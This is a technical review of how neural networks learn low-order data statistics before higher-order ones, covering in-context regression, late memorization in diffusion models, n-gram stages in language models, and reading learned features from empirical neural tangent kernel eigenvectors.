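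The cumulant of order $k$ is the part of the $k$th-order statistics that the lower orders do not determine. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the covariance, the third measures skewness, and the fourth (kurtosis) reflects how heavy the tails are. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants beyond the second are zero.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, conjectured that this order holds for any parametric classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent. They analysed a single sigmoid unit by expanding gradient flow for small weights. The weights first align with the difference between the class means, then turn towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which also uses the covariance within each class. The next correction involves the fourth cumulant.

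For deep networks, their evidence comes from experiments in which they trained a ResNet18 on imitations of CIFAR-10 and tested it on the real photographs. When the imitations were Gaussian images with each class's correct mean and covariance, the network's accuracy matched for about 50 steps that of a network trained on the photographs. With images from generative networks the match lasted about 1,000 steps, and with CIFAR-5m about 2,000. Belrose and colleagues added evidence in 2024, which Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Position* as U-shaped loss curves. One would expect this shape on data that keep only low-order statistics, because the loss rises again once the network starts to use statistics that those data lack.

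### Memorizing and generalizing in context

In in-context learning, a model infers a task from examples in its input, without changing its parameters. Turnbull and Simon analysed a version in which each task is a vector $\beta$ with $d$ coordinates. The model's input, or context, contains $L$ example pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, with $y_i=\beta\cdot x_i+\text{noise}$, and a final $x_{L+1}$ whose label the model must predict. The training tasks come from a fixed pool of vectors $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_N$, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Turnbull and Simon studied how well the model does on new tasks from that distribution.

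The best predictor for the training tasks compares the context with every task in the pool. If the noise has variance $\epsilon^2$, it is

$$f_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\beta_t\cdot x_{L+1}}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad w_t=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\sum_{i=1}^L(y_i-\beta_t\cdot x_i)^2\Big).$$

This is the memorizing solution. The generalizing solution, which is best for new tasks, is ridge regression on the examples in the context. Training rewards only the memorizing solution, so it is puzzling that trained models often behave like the generalizing one.

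#### A pool of two tasks

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the pool contains only the tasks $\beta=+1$ and $\beta=-1$, and the context contains a single measurement $b=\beta+\text{noise}$, with noise variance 0.25. The memorizing estimate of the task is $\tanh(4b)$, which is close to $+1$ or $-1$ for most measurements. The best linear estimate is $0.8b$, which depends on the pool only through its mean, 0, and its variance, 1.

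If new tasks come from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance, $0.8b$ is the best estimate of any kind, even though we found it by fitting two tasks. The table gives the expected squared error as a learner picks up more of the memorizing solution.

| Part learned | Error on the two training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average task only | 1 | 1 |
| Linear part | 0.20 | 0.20 |
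| Everything | 0.07 | 0.43 |

The higher-degree parts pull every estimate towards a task in the pool. If a new task has $\beta=2$ and the measurement is also 2, the linear estimate is 1.6 and the memorizing estimate is 1.0. The error on the training tasks falls throughout training, while the error on new tasks falls and then rises.

#### The kernel's version

In the full problem, the sum $\sum_i y_ix_i$ serves as the measurement, because it is roughly proportional to $\beta$ when the context is long. This sum is quadratic in the context, and multiplying it by $x_{L+1}$ gives a polynomial of degree 3. Turnbull and Simon approximated the eigenfunctions of rotation-invariant kernels by building polynomials degree by degree, as in the Hermite construction. The contexts are not Gaussian when the pool has more than one task, so most of the resulting polynomials are not Hermite. The approximation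 has no general proof, but it agreed well with numerically computed eigenfunctions for four kernels.

By symmetry, the memorizing solution has no even-degree part. Its odd-degree parts depend on the task pool as follows.

| Degree in the context | Highest statistic of the task pool involved | Main effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean | Uses the average training task |
| 3 | Covariance | Estimates the task from the context |
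| 5 | Third cumulant | Pulls the estimate towards training tasks |
| 7 | Fourth cumulant | Pulls it further |

The generalizing solution is approximately the memorizing solution without its terms above degree 3. A kernel learns the lower degrees from fewer examples, so it comes close to the generalizing solution before it memorizes.

Their main example has 16 training tasks in five dimensions and seven example pairs per context. In the first phase, the kernel predicts with the average training task. In the second, it learns the degree-3 part, and the error on new tasks approaches that of the generalizing solution. In the third, it learns higher degrees, and the error on new tasks rises towards that of the memorizing solution. Measured errors agreed with the learning-curve equations up to 50,000 training contexts. Most of the third phase lies beyond that range and is only predicted, using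 curves that Turnbull and Simon extended to $10^{12}$ contexts.

These numbers are so large because about $L^2d^2/2$ quadratic eigenfunctions have larger eigenvalues than the useful degree-3 one. The target contains none of them, but they still take up examples under the conservation law for learnability. Turnbull and Simon made the experiment feasible by removing many of the irrelevant components from the kernel.

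They observed all three phases in a network with a frozen random first layer, which also has a fixed kernel. With eight tasks in four dimensions, it learned the degree-3 part after roughly $10^5$ to $10^6$ contexts, and the error on new tasks began to rise around $10^7$. In 2023, Singh and colleagues had seen transformers gain and then lose in-context learning. Most later explanations assume that two mechanisms compete inside the network. In the kernel account, the model fits a single target and generalizes best before it has finished fitting it.

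Even a learner that stops at the right moment usually falls short of the generalizing solution. With $L$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the degree-3 part on average moves the inferred task only a fraction $L/(L+d+1)$ of the way from the average training task to the true one. This is 54% for seven examples in five dimensions and 96% for 96 examples in three dimensions. The main example uses inputs adjusted within each context, which removes much of this shortfall. An uneven task covariance causes further error.

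The number of training tasks can matter little. Turnbull and Simon trained a frozen-layer network on four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, with 96 examples per context. The network generalized almost perfectly to new tasks and had not begun to memorize the four tasks after nearly a billion contexts. Raventós and colleagues had earlier found that transformers generalize when the pool of training tasks is large enough. In the kernel account, a large random pool helps because its mean and covariance are close to those of the Gaussian distribution and its higher cumulants are small.

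### Transformers with higher-order statistics removed

A transformer's kernel changes during training, so the calculations above don't apply to it directly. Turnbull and Simon tested whether the same statistics determine when a transformer memorizes. They trained 12-layer models with Adam on pools of 256 tasks in eight dimensions, with 16 examples per context. Every pool had mean zero and the same variance in every direction.

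| Task pool | Higher-order statistics | Result within 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian draws | Left as drawn | Approached the generalizing solution, then memorized |
| Symmetric, partial kurtosis | Odd cumulants zero, fourth cumulant cut to 30% | Memorized later |
| Symmetric, no kurtosis | Odd cumulants zero, fourth cumulant almost zero | Kept generalizing |

The two symmetric pools contain the negative of every task, so all their odd cumulants are zero. Comparing them with each other is cleanest, because the random pool also had a third cumulant and the procedure that constructed the symmetric pools also reduced sixth-order statistics. The symmetric pools are meant to differ in the size of the fourth cumulant, and the model memorized only when some of it remained.

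This is good evidence that transformers learn this task from low-order statistics first, even though they can learn features. It is weaker evidence for the kernel theory, because any learner that used low-order statistics before high-order ones would show the same ranking. The experiment also did not measure the transformer's eigenfunctions or compare its training times with eigenvalues, and the task is unusually simple, with Gaussian inputs and linear rules.

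### Why diffusion models memorize late

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. To train one, researchers add noise to the training images and have the network estimate that noise. With a finite training set, a network that minimized its estimation error exactly would generate copies of the training images. In practice, models produce new images for a long time during training before they begin to copy.

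Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, traced this delay to the eigenvalues of the NTK. They considered $n$ images with $d$ pixels each and $m$ noisy copies of every image, all at one noise level. Their kernel matrix compares all $nm$ noisy images with each other. In the fixed-kernel regime and in their units of time, an eigenvector with matrix eigenvalue $\lambda$ takes a time of order

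$$\tau_\lambda\sim\frac{nm}{d\,\lambda}.$$

When $n$ is much larger than $d$ but still proportional to it, the eigenvalues that matter fall into two groups:

$$\lambda_{\text{gen}}\sim\frac{nm}{d},\qquad \lambda_{\text{mem}}\sim m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau_{\text{gen}}\sim1,\qquad \tau_{\text{mem}}\sim\frac nd.$$

The eigenvectors in the first group follow the principal components of the data, and learning them fits the part of the answer that depends on the covariance. All $nm$ noisy images contribute to these eigenvectors, so their eigenvalues grow with the number of images. The eigenvectors in the second group contain the noise that distinguishes one copy of an image from another. Only the $m$ copies of the same image contribute to each of these, so adding other images does not increase its eigenvalue. Doubling the training set therefore doubles the time until memorization but does not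 change the time to learn the covariance. With only one noisy copy per image, the second group does not exist.

Larger training sets also reveal higher-degree structure. If $n$ lies well between $d^k$ and $d^{k+1}$, the first group splits by polynomial degree, up to degree $k$. The last column gives the times for $d=100$ and $n=100{,}000$, ignoring constants.

| Component | Matrix eigenvalue | Learning time | Example |
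|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | $nm/d$ | $1$ | 1 |
| Degree 2 | $nm/d^2$ | $d$ | 100 |
| Noise specific to one image | $m$ | $n/d$ | 1,000 |

The model thus learns every degree that its sample size allows before it begins to memorize. In this range of $n$, it memorizes the training images only partially, because a kernel needs far more examples to reproduce them exactly.

Urfin and colleagues also calculated the error that results from training to the end when the data vary equally in all directions. The memorization group then leaves a systematic error that does not shrink with more images. In numerical solutions of their equations with the best penalty, which acts much like early stopping, the squared systematic error falls as $1/n^2$ and the variation between training sets as $1/n$. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues independently reached a similar overall picture using an exact average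 over the noise.

#### Faces

The experiments used greyscale CelebA photographs of faces, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. For the NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network, the eigenvalues again formed two groups, and only the first grew with $n$. However, the first group contained about $n$ eigenvalues, whereas the theory predicts $d$. The researchers suggest this is because natural images vary much more in some directions than in others.

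They then generated images with only the top $r$ eigenvectors, which roughly corresponds to stopping training at a chosen time. With enough training images, quality improved at about the same $r$ regardless of $n$, whereas copying began at an $r$ proportional to $n$. When the training set was small, copying started before the images became plausible. With 3,072 training images and eight noisy copies of each, small values of $r$ gave blurred faces, and larger values gave sharp new faces that differed from the paired training image in hairstyle, accessories or apparent gender. With all 24,576 eigenvectors, every displayed face was a copy of a training image.

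To study a case with feature learning, Urfin and colleagues trained a U-Net, a convolutional architecture common in diffusion models, on 256 faces. The gap between the two groups of eigenvalues existed at the start of training and became sharper, while the fraction of memorized images rose from 0 to 0.86. They repeated the training with a penalty that suppressed the modes below the $n$th eigenvalue, and updated the penalty's strength as the kernel changed. The memorized fraction stayed at zero for 10,000 steps, compared with about 0.5 without the penalty, and the test loss was no worse.

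This intervention links the small eigenvalues to memorization in a network whose kernel changes. It does not confirm the formula for $\tau_{\text{mem}}$ in such a network, because that would require training on sets of different sizes. The memorized fractions are also not estimates of how often a model would copy training images in ordinary use, because generation started from the same noise that training had paired with particular images.

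### Single words, pairs and longer patterns

For text, the lowest-order statistic is unigram frequency, which is how often each word occurs. Bigram statistics describe which word follows which, and trigram statistics describe which word follows each pair of words. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) According to Biderman and colleagues, Michaelov and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model's predictions correlate with unigram probabilities very early in training, then with bigrams, then with trigrams. They also report that Chang and Bergen found the same year that a part of the network responsible for bigram predictions forms early. These patterns hold across model sizes and architectures.

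No eigenfunction calculation predicts this order for a language model. The closest spectral derivation is for word2vec-like models, which learn directions of a co-occurrence matrix one at a time. The order formally resembles the polynomial case, because if each word has its own input coordinate, a unigram prediction is a constant function of the context, a bigram prediction is linear, and a trigram prediction also needs products of two coordinates. But a rule that uses only the word two places back is also linear, so degree alone gives no reason to expect a network to learn it later than a bigram rule.

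*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) gives a different explanation for small transformers trained on synthetic text. Each sequence was generated from its own randomly chosen rule, which the model had to estimate from the sequence. When the next token depended on the previous three, the loss plateaued at levels that matched the losses of unigram, bigram and trigram predictions.

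Their explanation is based on the shape of the loss. Suppose the model predicts correctly given only the last token, and its gradient also depends only on that token and the sequence's rule. Then the remaining error averages to zero for every value of the last token, so the average gradient is also zero. Varre and colleagues constructed transformer parameters that nearly satisfy this condition for each shorter pattern. The gradient at these parameters approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the weights get larger.

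This explains why training slows down at each stage, much as it does near a saddle in a linear network. The explanation does not use the eigenvalues of a kernel, and a list of near-stationary points does not by itself determine the order in which training reaches them.

### Frequent patterns or low-order patterns

Biderman and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that networks might learn common patterns first. Low-order statistics would then come first only because nature, or the way people collect data, makes such patterns common. This is a serious alternative explanation in the case of language, since a word pair can never occur more often than either of its words.

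A small kernel shows how the two explanations overlap. Let the similarity between two contexts be $A$ if their last words match, plus $B$ if their last two words match. Suppose a word of frequency $p$ follows each of ten other words equally often, so that each pair has frequency $p/10$. On such contexts, the eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_{\text{word}}=Ap+\frac{Bp}{10},\qquad \lambda_{\text{pair}}=\frac{Bp}{10}.$$

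The word's eigenfunction gives the bigram part of a prediction, and the pairs' eigenfunctions give what the previous word adds. Even if $A=B$, so that the kernel weights words and pairs equally, it learns the bigram part eleven times as fast as the previous word's contribution. It can also learn the pairs for a common word before it learns a rare word. With $A=B=1$, the pairs for a word of frequency 5% have eigenvalue 0.005, whereas a word of frequency 0.1% has eigenvalue 0.0011. The kernel would learn all words before any pairs only if $A$ were much larger than $B$. Frequency therefore helps determine the eigenvalues of a fixed kernel, so a frequency effect would not refute a spectral explanation.

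The frequency account fits the diffusion result well, because a shared pattern appears in all the images, while an image-specific one appears only in copies of that image. The transformer experiments on in-context learning are harder to explain this way. All three pools had 256 equally likely tasks, so task frequency cannot explain why the time of memorization changed with the pool's higher cumulants.

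For language models, the correlations with unigrams, bigrams and trigrams do not show whether the models learn frequent patterns first or short patterns first. Comparing common word pairs with rare single words would, because the models would learn the pairs first only if frequency sets the order.

Biderman and colleagues also warn against equating low-frequency bias with low-order bias. "Frequency" here means how fast a function varies, not how often a pattern occurs. Low-frequency bias concerns the function that the network computes, while low-order bias concerns which statistics of the data influence that function. The single sigmoid unit of Refinetti and colleagues shows the difference, because its decision boundary stays a straight line while its weights come to depend on higher cumulants. The two biases coincide when a kernel's eigenfunctions are polynomials ordered by degree, because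 a higher degree then means both a more complicated function and a higher-order statistic.

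## Reading learned features from the tangent kernel of a trained network

When a network learns features, its NTK changes in a way that depends on the labels. The eigenvectors of the trained kernel might therefore reveal what the network has learned, including properties of the inputs that nobody labelled. Interpretability researchers need a way to find such features, which they define as recognisable properties that the network detects, for example that the next word is likely to be a verb. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) observes that defining feature learning as a change in the NTK is mathematically precise but gives little help with interpretation.

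Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, proposed computing the empirical NTK after training, taking its leading eigenvectors over a dataset, and treating each one as a candidate feature. An eigenvector and a feature detector both assign a number to every input in the dataset, but no theorem guarantees that the two agree. The networks that Lin studied are outside the fixed-kernel regime, so the proposal is a conjecture that only experiments can support.

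### The procedure

1. Choose a dataset of $N$ inputs. To find out which part of the network a feature belongs to, use only the gradients with respect to one layer's parameters, which gives a layerwise kernel.
2. Reduce the kernel to a single matrix. A network with $C$ outputs has a $C\times C$ block of kernel values for each pair of inputs. One can keep a single output and work with an $N\times N$ matrix, or arrange all the blocks in a "flattened" matrix with $NC$ rows.
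3. Compute the leading eigenvectors.
4. Compare each eigenvector with a list of feature values for the same inputs, or look at the inputs with the highest scores and try to name what they share.

In a large model, step 3 needs a method that never stores the kernel. For 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million parameters, the gradients alone would take up 40,000 GB. Let $J$ be the table of gradients, with one row for each input and output, so that the kernel matrix is $\mathbf K=JJ^\top$. Its product with a vector $v$ is

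$$\mathbf Kv=J(J^\top v).$$

The product $J^\top v$ is a weighted sum of gradients, which is a direction in parameter space. Multiplying by $J$ then gives the rate at which each output changes when the parameters move in that direction. Standard software can do both calculations in small batches. The Lanczos algorithm builds approximate eigenvectors from repeated products of this kind, and Lin used $2k$ such products to find the top $k$ eigenvectors.

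Language models pose a further difficulty because they have one output for every token in the vocabulary. Gemma-3-270M, a small model from Google, has 262,144 outputs, so a flattened eigenvector over 1,024 inputs would have 268 million entries. But the outputs are a fixed linear function of the last hidden layer, which has only 640 units. Lin used this to replace the matrix with a smaller one that has the same nonzero eigenvalues but eigenvectors with only 655,360 entries.

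To score a new input $x$, one uses the Nyström extension of the eigenvector $\psi$, which apart from its scale is

$$F_\psi(x)=\sum_i\psi(x_i)\,K(x_i,x).$$

### Modular addition and grokking

Lin first tested the method on networks whose internal algorithm other researchers had already worked out. The task was to add two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 29. The network had 512 hidden units that square their inputs, and it trained on 70% of the 841 possible pairs.

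Such networks often show grokking, a delayed and usually sudden jump in accuracy on unseen data. Here the test accuracy jumped from 0% to 100% between about epoch 75 and epoch 100, after the training accuracy had reached 100%.

After grokking, the hidden units receive waves in the two numbers, such as $\cos(2\pi ka/29)$ and $\cos(2\pi kb/29)$, with various phases. Squaring their sum produces waves in $a+b$ and in $a-b$. The output for each possible answer $q$ is then the sum of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-q)/29)$ over the 14 frequencies, which is 14 if $q$ is the right answer and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise.

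There are four families of 28 waves, in $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$, each with a sine and a cosine at every frequency. The spectrum of the trained kernel had two blocks of 56 eigenvalues, with a sharp drop after each. Lin measured how much of each family lay in each block, on a scale where 28 means all of it.

| Eigenvectors | Waves in $a$ | Waves in $a+b$ | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top block (1–56) | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
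| Lower block (57–112) | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

The top block also contained the waves in $b$, and the lower block those in $a-b$.

The match is very close, but the top block is little evidence of learning because it exists before training. Each input has a 1 in the positions for its values of $a$ and $b$ and 0 everywhere else. The inner product of two inputs is therefore 2 if the pairs are identical, 1 if they share only $a$ or only $b$, and 0 otherwise. If a function of $a$ alone averages to zero, averaging it against this inner product multiplies it by $1/29$. The same holds for functions of $b$ alone, which gives 56 eigenfunctions with the same eigenvalue. The rest of the kernel has roughly the same symmetry at initialization and leaves this block in place.

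The match is not specific to waves. The 28 waves in $a$ span every function of $a$ that averages to zero, so any other set of functions with the same span would score equally high.

The lower block is more informative. Apart from the constant and the functions of one number alone, there are 784 independent functions of the pair. Training moved 56 of them to the front, the same 56 that the known algorithm uses. The half that are waves in $a+b$ are less surprising, because they span all functions of the correct answer, and earlier work had found that trained kernels align with labels. The waves in $a-b$ are better evidence for Lin's proposal, because the network's squared units produce them even though they do not help determine the answer.

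The lower block's overlap with the waves in $a+b$ was small at the start and rose smoothly until about the end of grokking. It rose fastest near the onset of grokking, around epoch 75. Lin suggests that a similar signal might one day help monitor when a model acquires a feature. In this experiment, the overlap rose at about the same time as test accuracy, so it gave no clear advance warning. Computing it also required knowing which waves to look for.

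#### A transformer that uses few frequencies

A one-layer transformer provides a stricter test because it solves the same task with only a few frequencies, which vary between training runs. In Lin's main run, the transformer used two, $k=1$ and $k=12$. A sine and a cosine at each frequency make four waves, so a perfect overlap is 4. Lin used a separate kernel for each layer because their sizes differed by orders of magnitude.

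| Parameters | Eigenvectors | Best match at the two frequencies | Overlap (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (value and output) | 1–5 | Wave in $a$ plus the same wave in $b$ | 3.86 |
| MLP input matrix | 1–5 | Wave in $a$ plus the same wave in $b$ | 3.89 |
| MLP output matrix | 1–5 | Wave in $a$ plus the same wave in $b$ | 3.90 |
| MLP output matrix | 6–9 | Wave in $a+b$ | 3.94 |
| Unembedding matrix | 1–5 | Wave in $a+b$ | 3.97 |
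| Unembedding matrix | 6–9 | Wave in $a$ plus the same wave in $b$ | 3.92 |

The MLP is the block of ordinary hidden units inside a transformer, and the unembedding matrix turns the last hidden layer into outputs. Random directions scored between 0.10 and 0.16. Unlike the first network, this one uses only part of the space of functions of $a+b$, and the kernel identified that part. The alignment of the unembedding kernel again rose fastest near the onset of grokking, around epoch 200.

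Four other runs showed the same general pattern, but with weaker matches. In a run with four key frequencies, eigenvectors of the MLP output matrix captured 4.35 out of a possible 8 for the waves in $a+b$. In another, which reached only 67% test accuracy, the figure was 3.43.

### Grammar in a small language model

Nobody knows the algorithm inside Gemma-3-270M, so Lin used grammar as the reference. The dataset had 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Lin chose 128 passages for each of eight parts of speech, so that the actual next word and the model's prediction both had that part of speech. An automatic tagger also recorded six other properties of the predicted word, such as past tense.

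At each of the 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of the kernel for the MLP output matrix and, for comparison, the top 25 principal components of the activations. For each grammatical property, Lin chose the best eigenvector and the best principal component on half of the passages and scored them on the other half. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random passage with the property ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

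| Property of the next word | Best NTK eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The NTK eigenvector scored higher than the principal component for all of the 14 properties except third person. When Lin repeated the test on three new samples of passages, principal components scored higher on zero, three and two properties respectively. Across all four samples, the NTK eigenvectors scored higher in 49 of 55 comparisons, often by a small margin.

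A high score does not show what an eigenvector responds to. Lin lists the 20 top-scoring passages for an eigenvector that tracks infinitives, such as "play" in "wanted to play". Fifteen end in "to", and the other five have "didn't" or "can" among their last two words. The eigenvector may therefore respond to the words at the end of the passage rather than the form of the next word. This test cannot separate the two because they almost always occur together in ordinary English.

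### Robust features and shortcuts in images

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) treated kernel eigenvectors as features before Lin did. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, they used this idea to study adversarial examples, which are images with a tiny deliberate change that makes an accurate classifier mislabel them. They split the kernel regression prediction into one function for each eigenvector. They called a function useful if it predicted the label better than guessing, and robust if it stayed accurate under such changes.

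On MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and airplanes, the functions with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. They were also similar across architectures, and some were easy to interpret. One seemed to represent an image's main colour and another its horizontal edges. Many functions with smaller eigenvalues were useful but not robust, and they looked like noise to humans. Since training with a fixed kernel fits the functions with the largest eigenvalues first, this could explain why networks become less robust as their accuracy improves.

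To remedy this, Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the robust functions. They gained some robustness on cars and airplanes, but on the ten digit classes they could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness.

These functions came from the kernels of infinitely wide networks, so they describe an architecture and a dataset before any feature learning. The researchers also tracked the empirical NTK of an ordinary convolutional network during adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The kernel rotated quickly at first, then settled much earlier than in standard training, with more of its weight in the top 20 eigenvalues.

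#### Why a shortcut can have a large eigenvalue

A function that still predicts the label after tiny pixel changes may predict it poorly on new data. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. A feature like the background, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argued that shortcuts tend to be leading eigenfunctions.

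Their derivation uses a linear network, whose infinite-width kernel is proportional to the inner product of two inputs. The inputs form clusters. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the data and has mean $\mu_k$, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters, the same in every direction. Applying the kernel's operator to a linear function $v\cdot x$ gives $x\cdot(\mathbb E[ss^\top]\,v)$, where

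$$\mathbb E[ss^\top]=\sigma^2I+\sum_k\pi_k\,\mu_k\mu_k^\top.$$

If the cluster means are perpendicular, each one defines an eigenfunction, with eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k=\sigma^2+\pi_k|\mu_k|^2.$$

A larger cluster therefore has a larger eigenvalue, and the network learns its direction sooner. In a biased dataset, the large clusters are the ones in which the shortcut works.

More training does not necessarily remove the imbalance. Under squared loss, the final weight on each direction is the average product of the label and the input's coordinate in that direction, divided by the direction's eigenvalue. The size of this weight is $\pi_k|\mu_k|/\lambda_k$. The table gives an example with means of length 1.

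| Variance within clusters | Cluster's share of the data | Eigenvalue | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 45% | 0.451 | 0.998 |
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.051 | 0.98 |

When the clusters are spread out, the majority direction keeps a much larger weight. When the clusters are tight, the network still learns the majority direction about nine times as fast, but the final weights are almost equal.

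Other researchers had blamed shortcuts mainly on cross-entropy loss, which pushes a classifier to separate the classes by the widest possible margin. Lim and colleagues showed that the imbalance remains in a linear network even when a strong penalty stops the margin from growing, so maximizing the margin cannot be the only cause.

The eigenvalue and the final weight can also change in opposite directions. In the example with variance 0.1, halving the length of the majority cluster's mean would lower the eigenvalue from 0.55 to 0.21 but raise the weight from 0.82 to 1.06. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well the spectrum can measure a shortcut's influence on a trained network.

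#### Tests on nonlinear networks

To test nonlinear networks, they measured how well the empirical NTK aligned with the true labels and with "shortcut" labels. On MNIST digits whose colour matched the label 95% of the time, the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network aligned better with colour than with the true labels. The gap was 0.098 after 1,000 steps, with a spread of 0.013 over five runs. When the shortcut was a small patch in the corner, alignment with the patch increased with patch size.

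The evidence from photographs is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet and built the shortcut labels from its predictions on test images. In Waterbirds, only waterbirds in front of water counted as positive. It is not very surprising that a network's kernel aligns with labels chosen to match its predictions. These labels also agree with the true ones on about 99% of the training images, so the two sets differed on only six or seven images in each sample of 500 used for the measurement. With cross-entropy loss, the gap was 0.015 with a spread of 0.045. The gap was clearer with squared loss, at 0.018 with a spread of 0.008.

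Leading eigenfunctions are not always shortcuts. In a dataset where most cats were dark and most dogs were light, the kernel of a ResNet18 trained from scratch aligned better with a shortcut label based partly on colour. When the network was first pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, its kernel aligned better with the true labels, and its predictions on test images also followed them more closely.

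### From an eigenvector to a feature

Eigenfunctions have to be uncorrelated with each other over the data, but real features often are correlated. Suppose each input has two coordinates, bird ($\pm1$) and background ($\pm1$), and the kernel is their inner product. If the two agree on 95% of the inputs, the eigenfunctions are proportional to

- bird + background, with eigenvalue 1.9, and
- bird − background, with eigenvalue 0.1.

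Neither eigenfunction is the bird alone or the background alone, so someone who looked only at the leading eigenvector would find a mixture and might name it after either one. If the two coordinates agree on only half of the inputs, both eigenvalues are 1 and every mixture of the coordinates is an eigenfunction. This difference comes from the dataset alone, because the network and its kernel are the same in both cases.

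This matters for the grammar test too, because Lin's passages contained equal numbers of eight parts of speech. That balance made the leading eigenvectors likely to follow parts of speech. On a different mixture of text, they might follow topic or style.

When eigenvalues are close, a small disturbance can rotate the eigenvectors by a large angle. For example, if two eigenvectors have eigenvalues 1 and 1.01, adding a term of size 0.01 that couples them rotates them by about 32 degrees. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5, the same term rotates them by about one degree. Lin avoided this problem for modular addition by comparing whole blocks of eigenvectors. The grammar test compared single eigenvectors, so it could have missed a feature spread over several of them.

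**The choice of layer.** The kernel for the unembedding matrix is the inner product of the last hidden layer's activations at two inputs. Its eigenvectors are the principal components of those activations, computed without subtracting the mean. In the one-layer transformer, the kernel for the MLP output matrix likewise reduces to the inner product of the MLP's hidden activations. An ordinary analysis of activations would therefore also give four of the six rows in the transformer table. In a deeper model, the kernel for an earlier layer multiplies the inner product of activations by a second factor, which compares how changes at that layer affect the outputs.

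Lin's baseline for Gemma was the principal components of the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. The NTK for the MLP output matrix instead contains the activations of the MLP's hidden units, so its advantage could come from those activations, from the factor that involves the outputs, or from both. Principal components of the hidden units would have been a more demanding baseline. The grammatical properties also describe the model's predicted next word, which favours any method that uses the outputs.

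If the trained kernel does not reproduce what the network computes, its eigenvectors are unlikely to explain the network. This can be checked by fitting the same data with the trained kernel and comparing the errors. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta, 2026) did this for a network that uses a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. The network's mean error was 2.11 K, and regression with the trained kernel had an error of 2.24 K.

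The initial NTK is a very weak baseline for judging the trained kernel. Its error was 21.7 K, while predicting zero for every material would have given an error of less than 20 K, since the network's average prediction was 17.5 K.

Kaplan and colleagues then used the leading eigenvectors of the trained kernel as coordinates for a map of materials, and found clusters that matched known families such as the cuprates. In the full kernel, two compounds with no elements in common, CeCoIn₅ and YbRh₂Si₂, were close together. Both contain electrons that behave as if unusually heavy, a property not included in the training labels. The researchers named the clusters after seeing them, and some had no obvious name.

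The main alternative for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active for any input. Its directions can overlap, so it can represent correlated features separately, and it can have many more directions than the layer has units. NTK eigenvectors are perpendicular over the dataset, and most inputs have some amount of each, but finding them requires no second network. Lin's 65,000 tokens were probably too few to train a sparse autoencoder, which is why the grammar test did not include one. Lin also cites findings that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. NTK eigenvectors avoid this variation, but they still depend on the dataset, the layer and how the outputs are treated. Without a direct comparison on the same model, there is little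 basis for preferring either method.

### Interventions that would test causality

All the matches so far are correlations. Lin states that the experiments do not show that an intervention based on the eigenvectors would change the model's behaviour. A model's kernel could contain information about a grammatical property that the model does not use to make its predictions.

One tempting experiment would prove very little. Every eigenvector $\psi$ of length 1 with matrix eigenvalue $\lambda$ has a matching direction in parameter space, $u=J^\top\psi/\sqrt\lambda$. Moving the parameters a small distance $\varepsilon$ along $u$ changes the outputs by

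$$\varepsilon Ju=\varepsilon\sqrt\lambda\,\psi.$$

The definition of the kernel implies that the outputs change in the pattern of the eigenvector whether or not the network uses the corresponding feature.

A better test would delete the part of the network's activations along one direction as it runs on new text, and measure the effect on its predictions. For a weight matrix, $u$ is itself a matrix, and its leading singular vectors give one such direction in the layer's inputs and one in its outputs. If an eigenvector tracks infinitives because the model uses that information, the deletion should damage predictions of infinitives and leave most others intact. Deleting a random direction, or a principal component of the same strength, should do damage that is less specific to infinitives.

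The addition networks would be a good place to start because the features they learn are already known. Removing the directions for the two key frequencies should destroy the transformer's accuracy, while removing those for other frequencies should hardly change it.

Changing the inputs would show what the eigenvector responds to. For Waterbirds, one could paste the same bird onto land and water backgrounds and see whether the score depends on the bird or the background. For Gemma, one could check whether the infinitive score stays high in sentences where "to" comes before a noun, as in "went to school".

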